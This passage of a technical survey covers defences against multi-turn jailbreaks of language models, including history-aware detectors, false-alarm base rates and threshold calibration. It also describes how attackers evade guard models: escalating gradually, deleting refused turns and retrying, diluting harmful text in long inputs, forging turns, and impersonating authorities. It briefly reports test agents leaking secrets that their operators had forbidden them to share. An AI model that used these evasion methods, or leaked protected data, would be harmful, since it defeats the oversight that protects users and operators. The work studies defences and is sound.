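| SpecGuard | Rule states and earlier facts | Match text in one round and update ten rules | 0.94 to 0.98 | 13.8 ms on average, four processes |

The scores can't be used to rank the detectors, because each team used different conversations and defined harmful conversations differently. Each team also tested its own system. Other detectors that use the history, such as TurnGate and Conf-Guard, focus on choosing which turn to intervene at.

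### Graphs of entities and paths through the conversation

*An attention-aware GNN-based input defender against multiturn jailbreak on LLMs* describes G-Guard, a detector that stores the history as a graph (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025; Chinese University of Hong Kong, Huawei and City University of Hong Kong). G-Guard extracts the people, objects and events in each user message, links those that are related, and merges the result with the graph from earlier messages, so a dangerous item from the second message can affect the verdict on the sixth, even if the sixth only alludes to it. G-Guard also searches a database of short labelled questions for the one most similar to the conversation and adds it to the graph as a reference. A neural network designed for graphs then classifies the current message.

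G-Guard's accuracy was 100% on conversations derived from HarmBench, 96% on a set generated with ChatGPT, and 76% on conversations derived from JailbreakBench, another standard test set. Every method's accuracy on the HarmBench set equals its recall, which suggests that the set contained no harmless messages, so the perfect score probably doesn't reflect how often G-Guard flags such messages by mistake. On JailbreakBench, the published figures imply a false-positive rate of about 27%.

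Without the database, the graph alone was just 53% accurate on JailbreakBench, barely better than guessing. The labelled questions came from the same sources as the tests, which probably made the right reference easier to find. All the attacks came from a single method. Huang and colleagues limit the size of the graph to keep the speed stable, but acknowledge that this can discard context in very long conversations.

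*PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) measures the shape of a conversation, without using rules or entities. It turns each message into a vector, so that the conversation becomes a path, and measures how far the path travels, whether it doubles back, and when it makes unusual jumps. The idea is that an attacker who steers the conversation towards a forbidden topic may leave a recognisable path before any message looks dangerous.

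Researchers generated 7,525 gradually escalating attacks on four models and trained a classifier to predict which would succeed. It initially reached an AUROC of 0.99, but mostly because it had learned to measure conversation length. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen successful attack scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, and 0.5 is guessing.) The attacking software stopped as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 rounds on average, whereas every failed attack ran to the limit of eight. When the researchers compared only the first six rounds of conversations that lasted at least that long, AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With the first two rounds, it was 0.61.

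That signal is weak, though it comes early. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.57 on the same six rounds and 0.49 on the first four. The data contain no harmless conversations, so nobody knows how often PsychoPass would flag an honest user.

The finding about length also matters for the other detectors. In Highflame's test, the median attack had seven turns and the median harmless conversation had four. A recurrent detector could easily learn this difference, and Albrethsen and colleagues don't report results for conversations of equal length. Zscaler added 278 long harmless conversations to its test for this reason.

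### Testing the history directly

None of these comparisons fully isolates the effect of the history, because the detectors also differ in their training data and encoders. A cleaner test is to run the same detector on the same conversations with and without the earlier messages. Qiu, of the Technical University of Munich, and Li, of the insurer Munich Re, did this in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (November 2026).

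Their detector, JDPI, uses an encoder trained to place harmful texts near each other and away from harmless ones. Software groups the examples of each kind into clusters and takes the centre of each cluster as a prototype. A new text gets its score from its distance to the nearest harmful prototype, $d_h$, and to the nearest harmless one, $d_b$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{-d_h/T}}{e^{-d_h/T} + e^{-d_b/T}}$$

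The constant $T$ controls how sharply the score changes with distance. If the two distances are equal, the score is 0.5.

Qiu and Li replayed 896 recorded conversations. They gave the detector either the current user message alone or all the user's messages so far, and counted a conversation as flagged if any turn crossed the threshold.

| | Current message | All user messages so far |
|---|---|---|
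| Accuracy | 77.23% | 89.29% |
| False-positive rate | 51.22% | 21.95% |
| Harmful conversations missed | 36 of 568 | 24 of 568 |
| Ordinary harmless conversations flagged | 48 of 168 | 0 of 168 |
| Harmless conversations with harmful-sounding words flagged | 120 of 160 | 72 of 160 |

Using the conversation history reduced both missed harm and false alarms, and it helped honest users most. It eliminated all the false alarms on ordinary conversations, but the detector still flagged 45% of the harmless conversations that contained alarming vocabulary. Context-free classifiers also struggle with this kind of text.

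The test is small, and all the conversations come from one dataset, which Gibbs and colleagues released with *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024). Its attacks replace words with agreed substitutes and spread the instructions over several turns, so a later message may make little sense without an earlier one. History is therefore probably more useful here than in an ordinary conversation. The recordings contain only the user's messages, which stayed the same whatever the detector did, whereas a real attacker would react to being blocked.

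The choice of threshold may also have widened the gap. Qiu and Li chose it using complete prompts, and an accumulated history looks much more like a complete prompt than a lone fragment does. The detector might have done better on single messages with a threshold chosen for them.

The direction of the effect does seem fairly stable. Qiu and Li saved six versions of the encoder during training. With the first, JDPI flagged every conversation both with and without history. With the other five, history raised accuracy by 9 to 13 percentage points. An ordinary classifier on the same encoder flagged everything, with or without history, for five of the six versions, so adding history doesn't help a detector whose threshold is badly wrong.

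### Do multi-turn attacks just get more tries?

Most of these designs assume that a multi-turn attack works because its turns build on each other. The 2025 paper *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* argues instead that much of these attacks' success comes from repeated attempts. If one attempt has a 10% chance of working and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 65% chance. Comparing a single-message attempt with a long conversation that includes many retries would then mostly measure the effect of the extra attempts.

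In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this. They ran five published attack methods against four models, first with up to 50 messages to the model, then with at most 10 messages, no fresh starts, and at most three retries per turn. Under the tighter limits, the success rates of three methods fell by between 12 and 36 percentage points. They also found that rerunning one fixed strategy with some random variation eventually worked about as well as going through a list of different strategies.

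But the other two methods lost at most 7.5 points. One of them looked strong mainly because its original judge was lenient. Its success rate on GPT-4o with the larger budget fell from 87% to 18% when Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree. The other method, which escalates gradually, still succeeded 67% of the time on GPT-4o with the smaller budget and all three judges. The experiment didn't eliminate retries, since even the smaller budget allowed some.

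Other results also suggest that repeated tries are not the whole explanation. *SoK* reports that a gradual build-up succeeded far more often than repeated rephrasing, and *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* reports that the same content can produce different outcomes when sent in one message or split across several. Retries seem to explain much of the success of some methods but little of the success of gradual escalation.

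A detector needs different evidence for repeated tries than for gradual escalation. Counting refusals could be enough to detect repeated tries, but it would also flag some honest users, since people naturally rephrase a question after a mistaken refusal. Gradual escalation may produce no refusals at all, so a detector has to compare what the turns are about.

The retries may also be missing from the transcript. When Ozmen and Majumdar generated attacks, their software deleted a refused exchange and tried again from the same point, so the final record shows only the attempt that wasn't refused. Anyone who controls the history that a developer's software sends can do the same. To catch this, the operator has to log every request as it arrives instead of relying on the transcript sent with the latest one.

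The designs differ in how well they could use such a log. DeepContext could keep the failed attempts in its hidden state, as long as the operator doesn't reset the state when the transcript changes. Zscaler trained its detector on 4,657 conversations in which the user kept rephrasing until the model gave in, but this helps only if the input includes the refusals. SpecGuard would miss the pattern, because refused requests match none of its rules. When it blocks a reply, it leaves that round out of its record, so the next attempt starts from the same state as the last.

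High recall also offers less protection than it seems to when an attacker can try repeatedly. A detector with a recall of 92% misses about one harmful conversation in twelve. If the misses were independent, an attacker who started ten separate conversations would have a 57% chance of getting at least one past it. If that happened, the detector would probably still have flagged eight or nine of the ten, but those alarms only help if the operator connects them to the same person.

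## Why is conversation history hard to analyse?

Even with the whole conversation, a detector has to infer a purpose the user may never have stated. Harmful conversations are also rare and sometimes very long, and the attacker writes part of each one. These problems also affect research data, because someone has to decide which conversations count as harmful.

### Two users with the same transcript

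Shen and colleagues point out that a series of ordinary-looking turns can come from either a harmless or a malicious user. A chemistry student and somebody planning a poisoning, for example, could ask the same questions in the same order, so the conversation history wouldn't help distinguish them. Similarly, if two bank clerks each write that a colleague has done the checks, and only one of them is lying, a detector that reads only the text has to give them the same score.

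Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, puts a number on this limit. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless cases that a monitor correctly lets through, so guessing gives 50%. For any monitor that reads a single transcript,

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}$$

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the transcripts of the two groups differ. It is 0 if both groups produce the same transcripts equally often, and 1 if no transcript could come from both. Suppose 30% of attackers write something that no honest user would write, and the rest write exactly what honest users do. TV is then 0.3, and the best possible balanced accuracy is 65%. A detector can reach this by flagging only those 30%. If it flags any of the other attackers, it also flags honest users who wrote the same thing.

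The inequality is an old result, but Xu uses it to separate what no monitor could detect from what a particular monitor misses. The experiments address a different problem, which is whether an assistant has given one customer another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood group in place of an address. A 20-line program scored 100%, but nine language models averaged 60.9%. When Xu told the models what to check, their average rose from about 59% to 84%.

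In the hardest version, the transcript contained no evidence either way, so the models could only guess. All six models scored 100% when they received the correct value from storage and a rule for comparing it with the answer. With the value but no rule, they averaged 68%. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are old now, but the same limit applies to newer ones. This suggests that the bank would gain more from looking up the record of the identity check than from reading the clerk's messages more carefully.

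Many services have no such record. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests giving more help to users who have proved their identity, with levels from basic registration to full identity checks. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models handle biological requests, warns that people share or fake credentials and that intent is harder to verify than identity. The system's purpose can also settle some cases. According to *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026), text that looks like an attack may be legitimate input for an agent that analyses security problems.

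Another option is to judge what the user has obtained instead of what the user wants, as Shen and colleagues do. The same questions can be safe if the assistant stays general and dangerous if it supplies details. *Magnet* (2026) also tracks a user's accumulated capability separately from their stated intent, because anybody can claim to be a student working on a class project.

The assistant's answers can also contain evidence that the user's messages lack. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), simulated attackers kept talking to models that had initially refused them. After 30 to 40 turns, Llama Guard rated around half or more of the attackers' messages as safe. It rated a smaller share of the models' answers as safe. Judging the answers is probably the best general remedy for ambiguity, but an honest researcher who needs the same details will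 also be refused.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations, of which 10 are harmful, and its detector has a recall of 90%. It flags 9 of the 10. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of conversations that are harmful, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate,

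$$\text{share of alarms that are correct} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

| False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 0.009% | 9 | 9 | 50% |

Better recall would barely reduce the share of alarms that are false. Catching all 10 harmful conversations instead of nine would add one correct alarm to about a thousand false ones. At the 1% false-positive rate, a reviewer who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 84 hours to find the nine harmful conversations.

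Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, which hides how few alarms would be correct when harmful conversations are rare. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) reports that 93.5% of its detector's alarms were correct on such a test, with a recall of 78.6% and a false-positive rate of 5.5%. On the 100,000 conversations above, the same detector would raise about 5,500 false alarms and 8 correct ones, so only about one alarm in 700 would be correct.

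The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common harmful conversations are, which operators may not know. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict misbehaviour by other models, assumes that 8% of cases are bad, using the rate of malicious user requests as the closest available substitute. If 8% of conversations were harmful, 89% of the alarms from a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would be correct, instead of 0.9%. But even a few per cent can be too rare for a weaker detector. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to look for hidden manipulation in models' answers, and found that the share of correct alarms collapsed when 5% of the answers were manipulative.

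An operator can estimate the true rate of harmful cases by having people review a random sample, but a small sample contains few or none. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that daily estimates for rare violations are very uncertain. Its remedies include pooling a week of data and sampling separately from groups with different levels of risk.

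A sample with no harmful cases still gives an upper limit on how common they are. If reviewers find none in $n$ random conversations, the true rate is probably below $3/n$, with 95% confidence. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) applies this rule to 600 random conversations with a mental-health chatbot, which clinicians reviewed for missed crises. The limit is 0.5%, which would still allow up to 500 missed crises in 100,000 conversations.

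A very low false-positive rate is hard to verify. By the same rule, a developer would need about 6,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 0.05%. Subramanian and colleagues' test had 182 harmless conversations, so even a perfect result would only have shown a rate below about 1.6%.

It is sensible to treat an alarm as a reason to look more closely, not as a finding against the user. A slower check then has to examine about 1,000 conversations instead of 100,000. The rates here are per conversation. A detector that runs at every turn has more chances to raise a false alarm, so its false-alarm rate per conversation will usually be higher than its rate per turn.

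### Harmful text in long inputs

Most developers train guard models on short texts. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard models on longer texts, counting strict and lenient settings of the same model separately. It placed a harmful text inside harmless Wikipedia passages and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Average recall fell by 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs. The table gives recall for six of the models.

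| Guard model | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

Some of the worst results come partly from malformed output. At the longest length tested, WildGuard failed to give a valid verdict about 40% of the time, and the researchers counted those failures as errors.

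Guard models seem to miss harmful text in long inputs mainly because the surrounding text dilutes it. Length itself was only a small part of the problem. When Chen and colleagues put Wikipedia text around a single copy of the harmful text, recall fell from 76% to 25%. When they filled the whole input with copies of the harmful text, recall fell from 85% to 68%. A guard model spreads its attention, the weights that determine how much each token affects its verdict, over the entire input. In six models they examined, the share of attention on the harmful text fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level.

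The effect also occurs when the filler is real chatbot conversations rather than encyclopaedia articles. In that test, average recall for the six models fell from 69% to 27%. But the harmful text in these tests was always complete in itself. Intent spread over several turns is harder to detect because a guard model has to find several weak pieces of evidence and connect them.

Cutting a long input into short pieces restores much of the lost recall. Chen and colleagues' version first checks the whole text. If it finds no harm, it can split the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, depending on the text's length, check each piece separately, and flag the input if any piece looks harmful. The average F1 of the six models rose from 0.65 to 0.82 on the main test, but the guard model has to process most long inputs twice.

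Splitting an input into more pieces also creates more chances for a false alarm. An input of 32,768 words makes 64 pieces of 512 words. If each harmless piece had an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm, 47% of harmless inputs of that length would be flagged. Splitting can also separate turns that are suspicious only when read together.

Detectors for prompt injection also have trouble with long text. For *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in research papers, résumés, email threads and code changes, and tested nine detectors on them. Most detectors either flagged nearly every document or missed nearly every attack. Prompt Guard 2 missed almost no attacks, but it flagged 41% to 95% of the harmless documents, depending on document type, compared with fewer than 1% of the harmless short tool results in AgentDojo. The first version of Prompt Guard raised few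 false alarms on the long documents but missed 37% to 98% of the attacks. When Liu and colleagues cut the documents into smaller segments, the detectors missed fewer attacks but raised more false alarms, and no segment size solved both problems.

Analysing short pieces of a conversation is useful for finding blatant content, but a detector also needs a way to compare distant turns, such as Zscaler's two-level design.

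### Does a signal from single prompts survive in dialogue?

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, University of Louisville, September 2026) tests GradSafe, a detector for single prompts, on conversations without changing how it scores text.

GradSafe uses gradients, which developers normally compute during training. A gradient gives the direction in which each of a model's parameters would have to change to make a particular output more likely. GradSafe pairs the user's text with a short agreeing reply and computes the gradient for a selected set of parameters. Harmful requests tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions, so the score is the cosine similarity between the new gradient $g(x)$ and an average from known harmful requests:

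$$S(x) = \cos\big(g(x),\, g_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

The score is close to 1 when the two directions nearly coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. The model doesn't have to generate an answer, so an operator can check the text before the model replies, but the operator needs access to the model's parameters.

The researchers scored each conversation by scoring groups of consecutive user turns and keeping the highest score. They tried groups of one to seven turns, and also scored all the user's turns together. The attacks were the 537 conversations in MHJ, a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks that people wrote by hand. For comparison, they used 2,000 real chatbot conversations from the WildChat dataset, with a similar distribution of lengths.

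They also ran an automated attack that escalates gradually, and kept the 149 conversations in which it succeeded. The table gives the AUROC against the WildChat conversations.

| User turns scored together | MHJ, Llama 3.1 8B | Automated attack, Llama 3.1 8B | MHJ, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

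The signal partly survives in the human-written attacks on Llama, but even the best setting caught only 51% of them at a false-positive rate of 10%. More context made the results worse, including in conversations with seven or more user turns. The researchers again attribute this to dilution, in which harmless turns pull the gradient away from the harmful direction. Single turns may have done better partly because of the attacks themselves, since MHJ classes 146 of the 537 as direct requests. Still, single turns did best for all six attack types with enough examples to compare.

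Dilution doesn't explain the results on Qwen, where scoring all the turns together worked slightly better than any other setting. The automated attack is a more serious problem, because its messages usually scored lower than ordinary conversations when three or more turns were scored together. The attacker's questions were neutral and formal, and the harmful details appeared in the model's answers, which this detector doesn't read.

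The researchers tried three fixes, including subtracting the effect of the context and building the harmful direction from conversations instead of single prompts. None beat the simple version. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, which used activations instead of gradients, found that the full conversation gave the best separation. The right amount of history seems to depend on the signal and the model, so a developer has to test each combination.

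### Evidence that the attacker wrote

A detector that uses conversation history relies partly on information supplied by the attacker. An attacker can make false claims, forge or delete turns, and include content intended to influence the detector.

One effective tactic is to pose as somebody with authority. In *LongPIBench*, planted messages that appeared to come from people such as conference organisers or hiring managers achieved the attacker's goal 61% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 98% on Qwen3.5-9B. Without an attack, the same outcomes occurred 8% and 10% of the time. These attacks targeted the model doing the task, but a judge model that reads the same text could be misled too.

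A guard model can also fail because it continues a pattern in the text it is supposed to classify. *LongGuard* includes attacks that put many example exchanges before the real request. One guard model, YuFeng-XGuard, gave an invalid verdict on 88% of them, and its recall was just under 11%. It caught all of them when the text was cut into pieces. An operator could instead treat an invalid verdict as an alarm, which would have caught nearly all of these attacks. But guard models sometimes fail to give a valid verdict on long harmless inputs too, so this would add false alarms.

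Operators can best protect against forged turns by keeping the history on their own servers. The operator's software records each user message and each answer as it occurs, and the detector reads this record instead of a transcript sent by the user's software. A user can then add messages but can't rewrite an answer or remove a refusal. Developers with good reasons to write assistant messages can still do so, as long as the software marks those messages as developer-written. Storing conversations raises questions about privacy and how long to keep the records.

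A server-held record shows who wrote something, but not whether it is true. It would contain the clerk's claim about the colleague exactly as the clerk wrote it. The detector therefore also needs the source of each part of the text. Subramanian and colleagues' detector adds a speaker code to each turn's vector. *Magnet* proposes separate labels for trusted and untrusted content, so that a request inside an untrusted document counts as an injection even if its stated purpose is harmless.

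The label has to come from the software, because an attacker can write any label into the text. At the bank, the software could label the remark about the colleague as the clerk's statement and accept only an entry from the account system as proof of a check.

Labels work less well if the language model itself has to enforce them. Liu and colleagues tested MetaSecAlign 8B, a small model trained to follow instructions in one part of its input and ignore those in another. The attack never succeeded when the untrusted part was only a paper's abstract, but it succeeded 78% of the time with the full paper. Putting markers around the untrusted text made almost no difference at either length. For important actions, it is safer to have ordinary software enforce the distinction.

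### Who wrote the test conversations

Researchers rarely have many real attacks they can share, so they write conversations themselves or generate them with models. The resulting datasets differ in who wrote the user's side and in what the labels describe.

| Collection | Who wrote the user's turns | What the labels describe | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHJ | People trying to break a model | The whole conversation and the tactic | Researchers have to add their own |
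| MTAG-Bench (Subramanian and colleagues) | Language models | The conversation, and for some attacks the turns and phrases that mattered | Includes twins of the attacks |
| MTID (Shen and colleagues) | An automated attack agent | The first turn at which the answers become sufficient for harm | The same agent, with harmless goals on similar topics |
| MindGuard's test set | Psychologists playing patients | Each user turn, given the turns before it | Low-risk conversations by the same psychologists |

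A label for the whole conversation takes the least work to produce, but it doesn't identify the turn where the problem began. A detector that learns from such labels may treat the harmless opening of an attack as evidence of harm. Labels for individual turns avoid this if the people assigning them have seen the relevant part of the history.

*MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers for mental-health chatbots that look for users who may be about to harm themselves or somebody else. The aim is to get help to people in danger rather than to catch misuse, but the problem of context is the same. A user who mentions a past suicide attempt may be discussing their history in therapy or describing a current risk, and the earlier turns help to distinguish the two.

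Ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot. Three others then rated each user message as safe, a risk of self-harm or a risk to others. They could read everything before the message, but they saw the chatbot's reply only after submitting a rating. A classifier in live use would have the same information.

The test set has 1,134 user turns in 67 conversations. Only 3.7% of the turns are unsafe, but 25.4% of the conversations contain at least one, so unsafe content looks much more common when counted by conversation. The three psychologists agreed unanimously on 94.4% of turns, but raters who called nearly everything safe would also agree most of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.57.

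At 90% recall, the larger MindGuard classifier wrongly flagged 3.1% of safe turns, compared with 6.6% for Llama Guard 3. On this test set, that gives MindGuard roughly 38 correct alarms and 34 false ones. Because only about 42 turns were unsafe, rating a few turns differently could noticeably change the comparison. Farinhas and colleagues also don't report results without the conversation history, so we can't tell how much the earlier turns helped.

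MindGuard's training labels are less realistic than its test labels. Crises are rare in real conversations, so the researchers used language models to generate the training conversations from about 300 scenarios they wrote with clinical experts. A judge model labelled the turns after reading all the user's messages, including later ones. Hindsight probably makes the labels more accurate, but the classifier can also learn from them to flag a message for a risk that only becomes clear in later messages.

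### Uncertain labels and misleading style

Labels from judge models can be unreliable. Subramanian and colleagues had two people review all 182 conversations labelled harmful in their test set, without showing them the labels. Only 117 struck both reviewers as at least partly unsafe. When a model's verdict was the only support for a label, both reviewers agreed with the label just 42% of the time.

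They agreed much more often, 84% of the time, when an experiment had confirmed which text mattered. In the experiment, software replaced a turn or phrase with something neutral, kept the user's other messages the same, and regenerated the assistant's answers. If the answers became much safer, the researchers labelled the original text as evidence. This is a better basis for a label than a model's opinion, although a real user might have replied differently to the new answers.

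Guard models disagree with each other as well. On 8,057 attack conversations from another collection, Llama Guard flagged 926 and ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, flagged 1,029. Only 255 conversations were on both lists. Using one model instead of the other to select harmful examples would therefore produce a very different dataset.

Synthetic conversations can also teach a detector to recognise a writing style instead of an intention. The gradient study, for example, first tested its detector against 183 harmless conversations about cooking, travel and similar topics, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated. They were polished, polite and mostly two turns long. With groups of three turns, the detector had an AUROC of 0.98 against these conversations and 0.76 against the real WildChat conversations. The threshold that worked best on the synthetic conversations flagged 8.7% of them but 90.9%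 of the real ones.

Matched pairs are the usual remedy. In MTAG-Bench, each attack from one of the two main sources has a harmless counterpart with the same scenario and a similar beginning, so the topic alone doesn't reveal which one is harmful. The benchmark also includes 587 harmless conversations full of safety-related language. Even with these pairs, when the researchers removed the part of their detector that compares turns, it got no worse at distinguishing harmful conversations from harmless ones, though it did get worse at identifying which turns mattered. The detector could still read the assistant's answers, so a single harmful answer may often have been enough to identify a harmful conversation.

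SpecGuard's results suggest that SafeDialBench has a similar problem, since the single-round rules did almost as well as the full set on the benchmark's Chinese conversations. A high score on a multi-turn test is therefore weak evidence that a detector uses history well.

Asking a language model to check a benchmark isn't enough either. Two leading models approved all 40 scenarios in an early version of Xu's benchmark. A simple statistical test then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could have succeeded by noticing that pattern. After Xu fixed the benchmark, three of the study's main findings no longer held. Before trusting a new collection of conversations, researchers can run similar checks for length, vocabulary and politeness, and then test the detector on real conversations from the service that will use it.

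## At which turn should a defence step in?

A live defence has to decide after each turn whether to step in, without knowing what comes next, whereas a person labelling a finished conversation can read every turn, including the harmful answer. If the bank's system ends the conversation when the clerk asks which identity checks a caller must pass, it also stops new employees who need to know. If it raises an alarm one turn after the assistant has released the account details, the alarm is correct but too late to protect the customer.

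A detector can recognise most attacks and still step in at the wrong turn. Shen and colleagues trained a small language model on conversations labelled only as harmful or harmless, without marking the turn where a harmful one became dangerous. The model missed only 8.9% of attacks, but it blocked 62.9% of attacks too early and also blocked 39.1% of harmless conversations. In their review of multi-turn jailbreaks, Li and colleagues recommend testing whether a monitor eventually finds the attack, when it intervenes, and how stable its decisions are as the conversation grows.

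### How much warning is possible

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures timing by "detection lead", which is how many turns before the first harmful answer the first alarm comes. If the harmful answer would come at turn 5, an alarm at turn 4 has a lead of 1, and an alarm at turn 6 has a lead of −1. The paper treats a longer lead as better, as long as false alarms stay rare. Shen and colleagues instead count an early block as a partial failure, because an honest user could have asked the same questions up to that point. Which view is right depends on what the alarm does, because closer monitoring does an honest user little harm, while ending the conversation does a lot.

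Warnings usually come only shortly before the harmful answer, if they come before it at all. SafeDream's average lead was between 1.06 and 1.20 turns on three collections of attacks. Five guard models that judged each turn separately reacted, on average, between 0.07 and 0.89 turns after the harmful answer.

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, found a similar limit in a test with two AI agents. One agent held a secret, such as an access token, that its operator had told it never to share, and the other kept asking for it for up to 20 rounds. Before each output, a probe read the first agent's activations. On Qwen3-32B, the probe distinguished the output that leaked the secret from others in the same scenario and round with an AUROC of 0.98. A simple word-based classifier trained on the same examples reached 0.96, so the labelled examples mattered more than the activations.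 But the probe was only modestly accurate at predicting a leak in the current round or the next, and poor at predicting whether the agent would ever leak.

### How false alarms build up

If a detector wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless turns, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation of $T$ turns is

$$1 - (1-f)^T$$

With $f$ at 0.1% and 50 turns, this is $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 4.9%.

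| False alarms per turn | 10 turns | 50 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |

False alarms are rarely independent across turns. A lesson on computer security may trigger them at many turns, while a conversation about cooking triggers none. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per turn and 50 turns per conversation, the share of conversations with at least one false alarm could be anywhere from 0.1%, if all the mistakes fell in the same few conversations, to 5%, if no conversation had more than one. Assuming independence gives about 4.9%, which is close to the worst case.

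At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless calls to the model, Raghav found that false alarms affected 59% of episodes. Independent mistakes would have affected about 69%, but the alarms clustered. Even 59% is far too many for a system that stops at every alarm. Clustering also means that the same people, such as security teachers, get most of the interruptions.

### Thresholds for repeated checks

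The simplest correction is to divide the acceptable false-alarm rate by the maximum number of turns in a conversation. To flag at most 1% of harmless conversations over 50 turns, the detector may flag at most 0.02% of their turns. This works even when errors on different turns are correlated, but the operator has to fix the maximum length in advance, and the stricter threshold misses more attacks.

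A better method is to calibrate on whole conversations. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) develops such a method for agents that may give wrong answers, and it carries over to harmful conversations. The developer collects harmless conversations, records the highest suspicion score in each, and sets the threshold so that about 99% of these scores fall below it. Each highest score already takes every turn into account, so it doesn't matter how long the conversation is or how mistakes on different turns are related.

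The procedure adds a margin for small samples. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%, a developer needs at least 299 harmless conversations. With fewer, the procedure sets the threshold so high that the detector never raises an alarm.

The scores themselves can also accumulate evidence. E-valuator divides the probability of the scores so far in a bad run by their probability in a good one:

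$$M_t = \frac{p(\text{scores up to step } t \mid \text{bad run})}{p(\text{scores up to step } t \mid \text{good run})}$$

$M_t$ starts at 1, and in a good run its expected value stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. An alarm set to go off when $M_t$ reaches 100 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, however long the run lasts. But this bound requires the exact probabilities, and developers have only estimates, so Sadhuka and colleagues still calibrate the threshold on recorded runs.

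SafeDream uses an older method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. At each turn it converts a risk score to log-odds, $\Lambda_t$, subtracts the average for harmless conversations, $\kappa$, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero:

$$G_t = \max(0,\ G_{t-1} + \Lambda_t - \kappa)$$

Suppose the alarm level is 3 and every turn scores 0.8 above the harmless average. The running total of these excesses reaches 3.2 at the fourth turn and triggers an alarm, although no single turn would have. If a suspicious turn is followed by a very ordinary one, the total falls back to zero.

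When the total is high but still below the alarm level, SafeDream uses a small network to simulate eight continuations with an attacker and eight with a harmless user, each three turns long. If the two groups diverge sharply, SafeDream raises the alarm early. Yan and colleagues report that these simulations account for most of the early detection. SafeDream wrongly flagged between 6.6% and 8.0% of harmless conversations.

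More elaborate rules don't always do better. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) compared E-valuator with one fixed threshold calibrated on whole conversations. On conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave, scored by Llama Guard, E-valuator caught more attacks but the fixed threshold raised its alarms earlier. On a second dataset of single exchanges, scored by a detector trained for that task, the fixed threshold caught more and raised its alarms earlier. No rule caught as many as 80% of the attacks using Llama Guard's scores, so a better detector would probably help more than a better rule.

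A threshold may also fail on a new kind of conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes three detectors whose thresholds were set to catch 90% of attacks in a benchmark. On about 1,000 harmless chatbot conversations from outside the benchmark, two raised no false alarms. The third flagged 11.6% of the conversations with a threshold from one version of the benchmark, and 20.0% with a threshold from a paraphrased version.

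### TurnGate

TurnGate is the detector that Shen and colleagues built to find the right turn. They published it in May 2026 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Its target is the closure turn, the earliest turn at which delivering the assistant's answer would give the user enough information to cause the harm:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\}$$

Here $g$ is the harmful goal, and $x_t$ contains the conversation so far, the current question and the answer the assistant has written but not yet delivered. $\mathrm{Suff}$ is 1 if a capable person could reach the goal with that information. A harmless conversation has no closure turn. TurnGate doesn't receive the goal, so its decisions depend only on the conversation.

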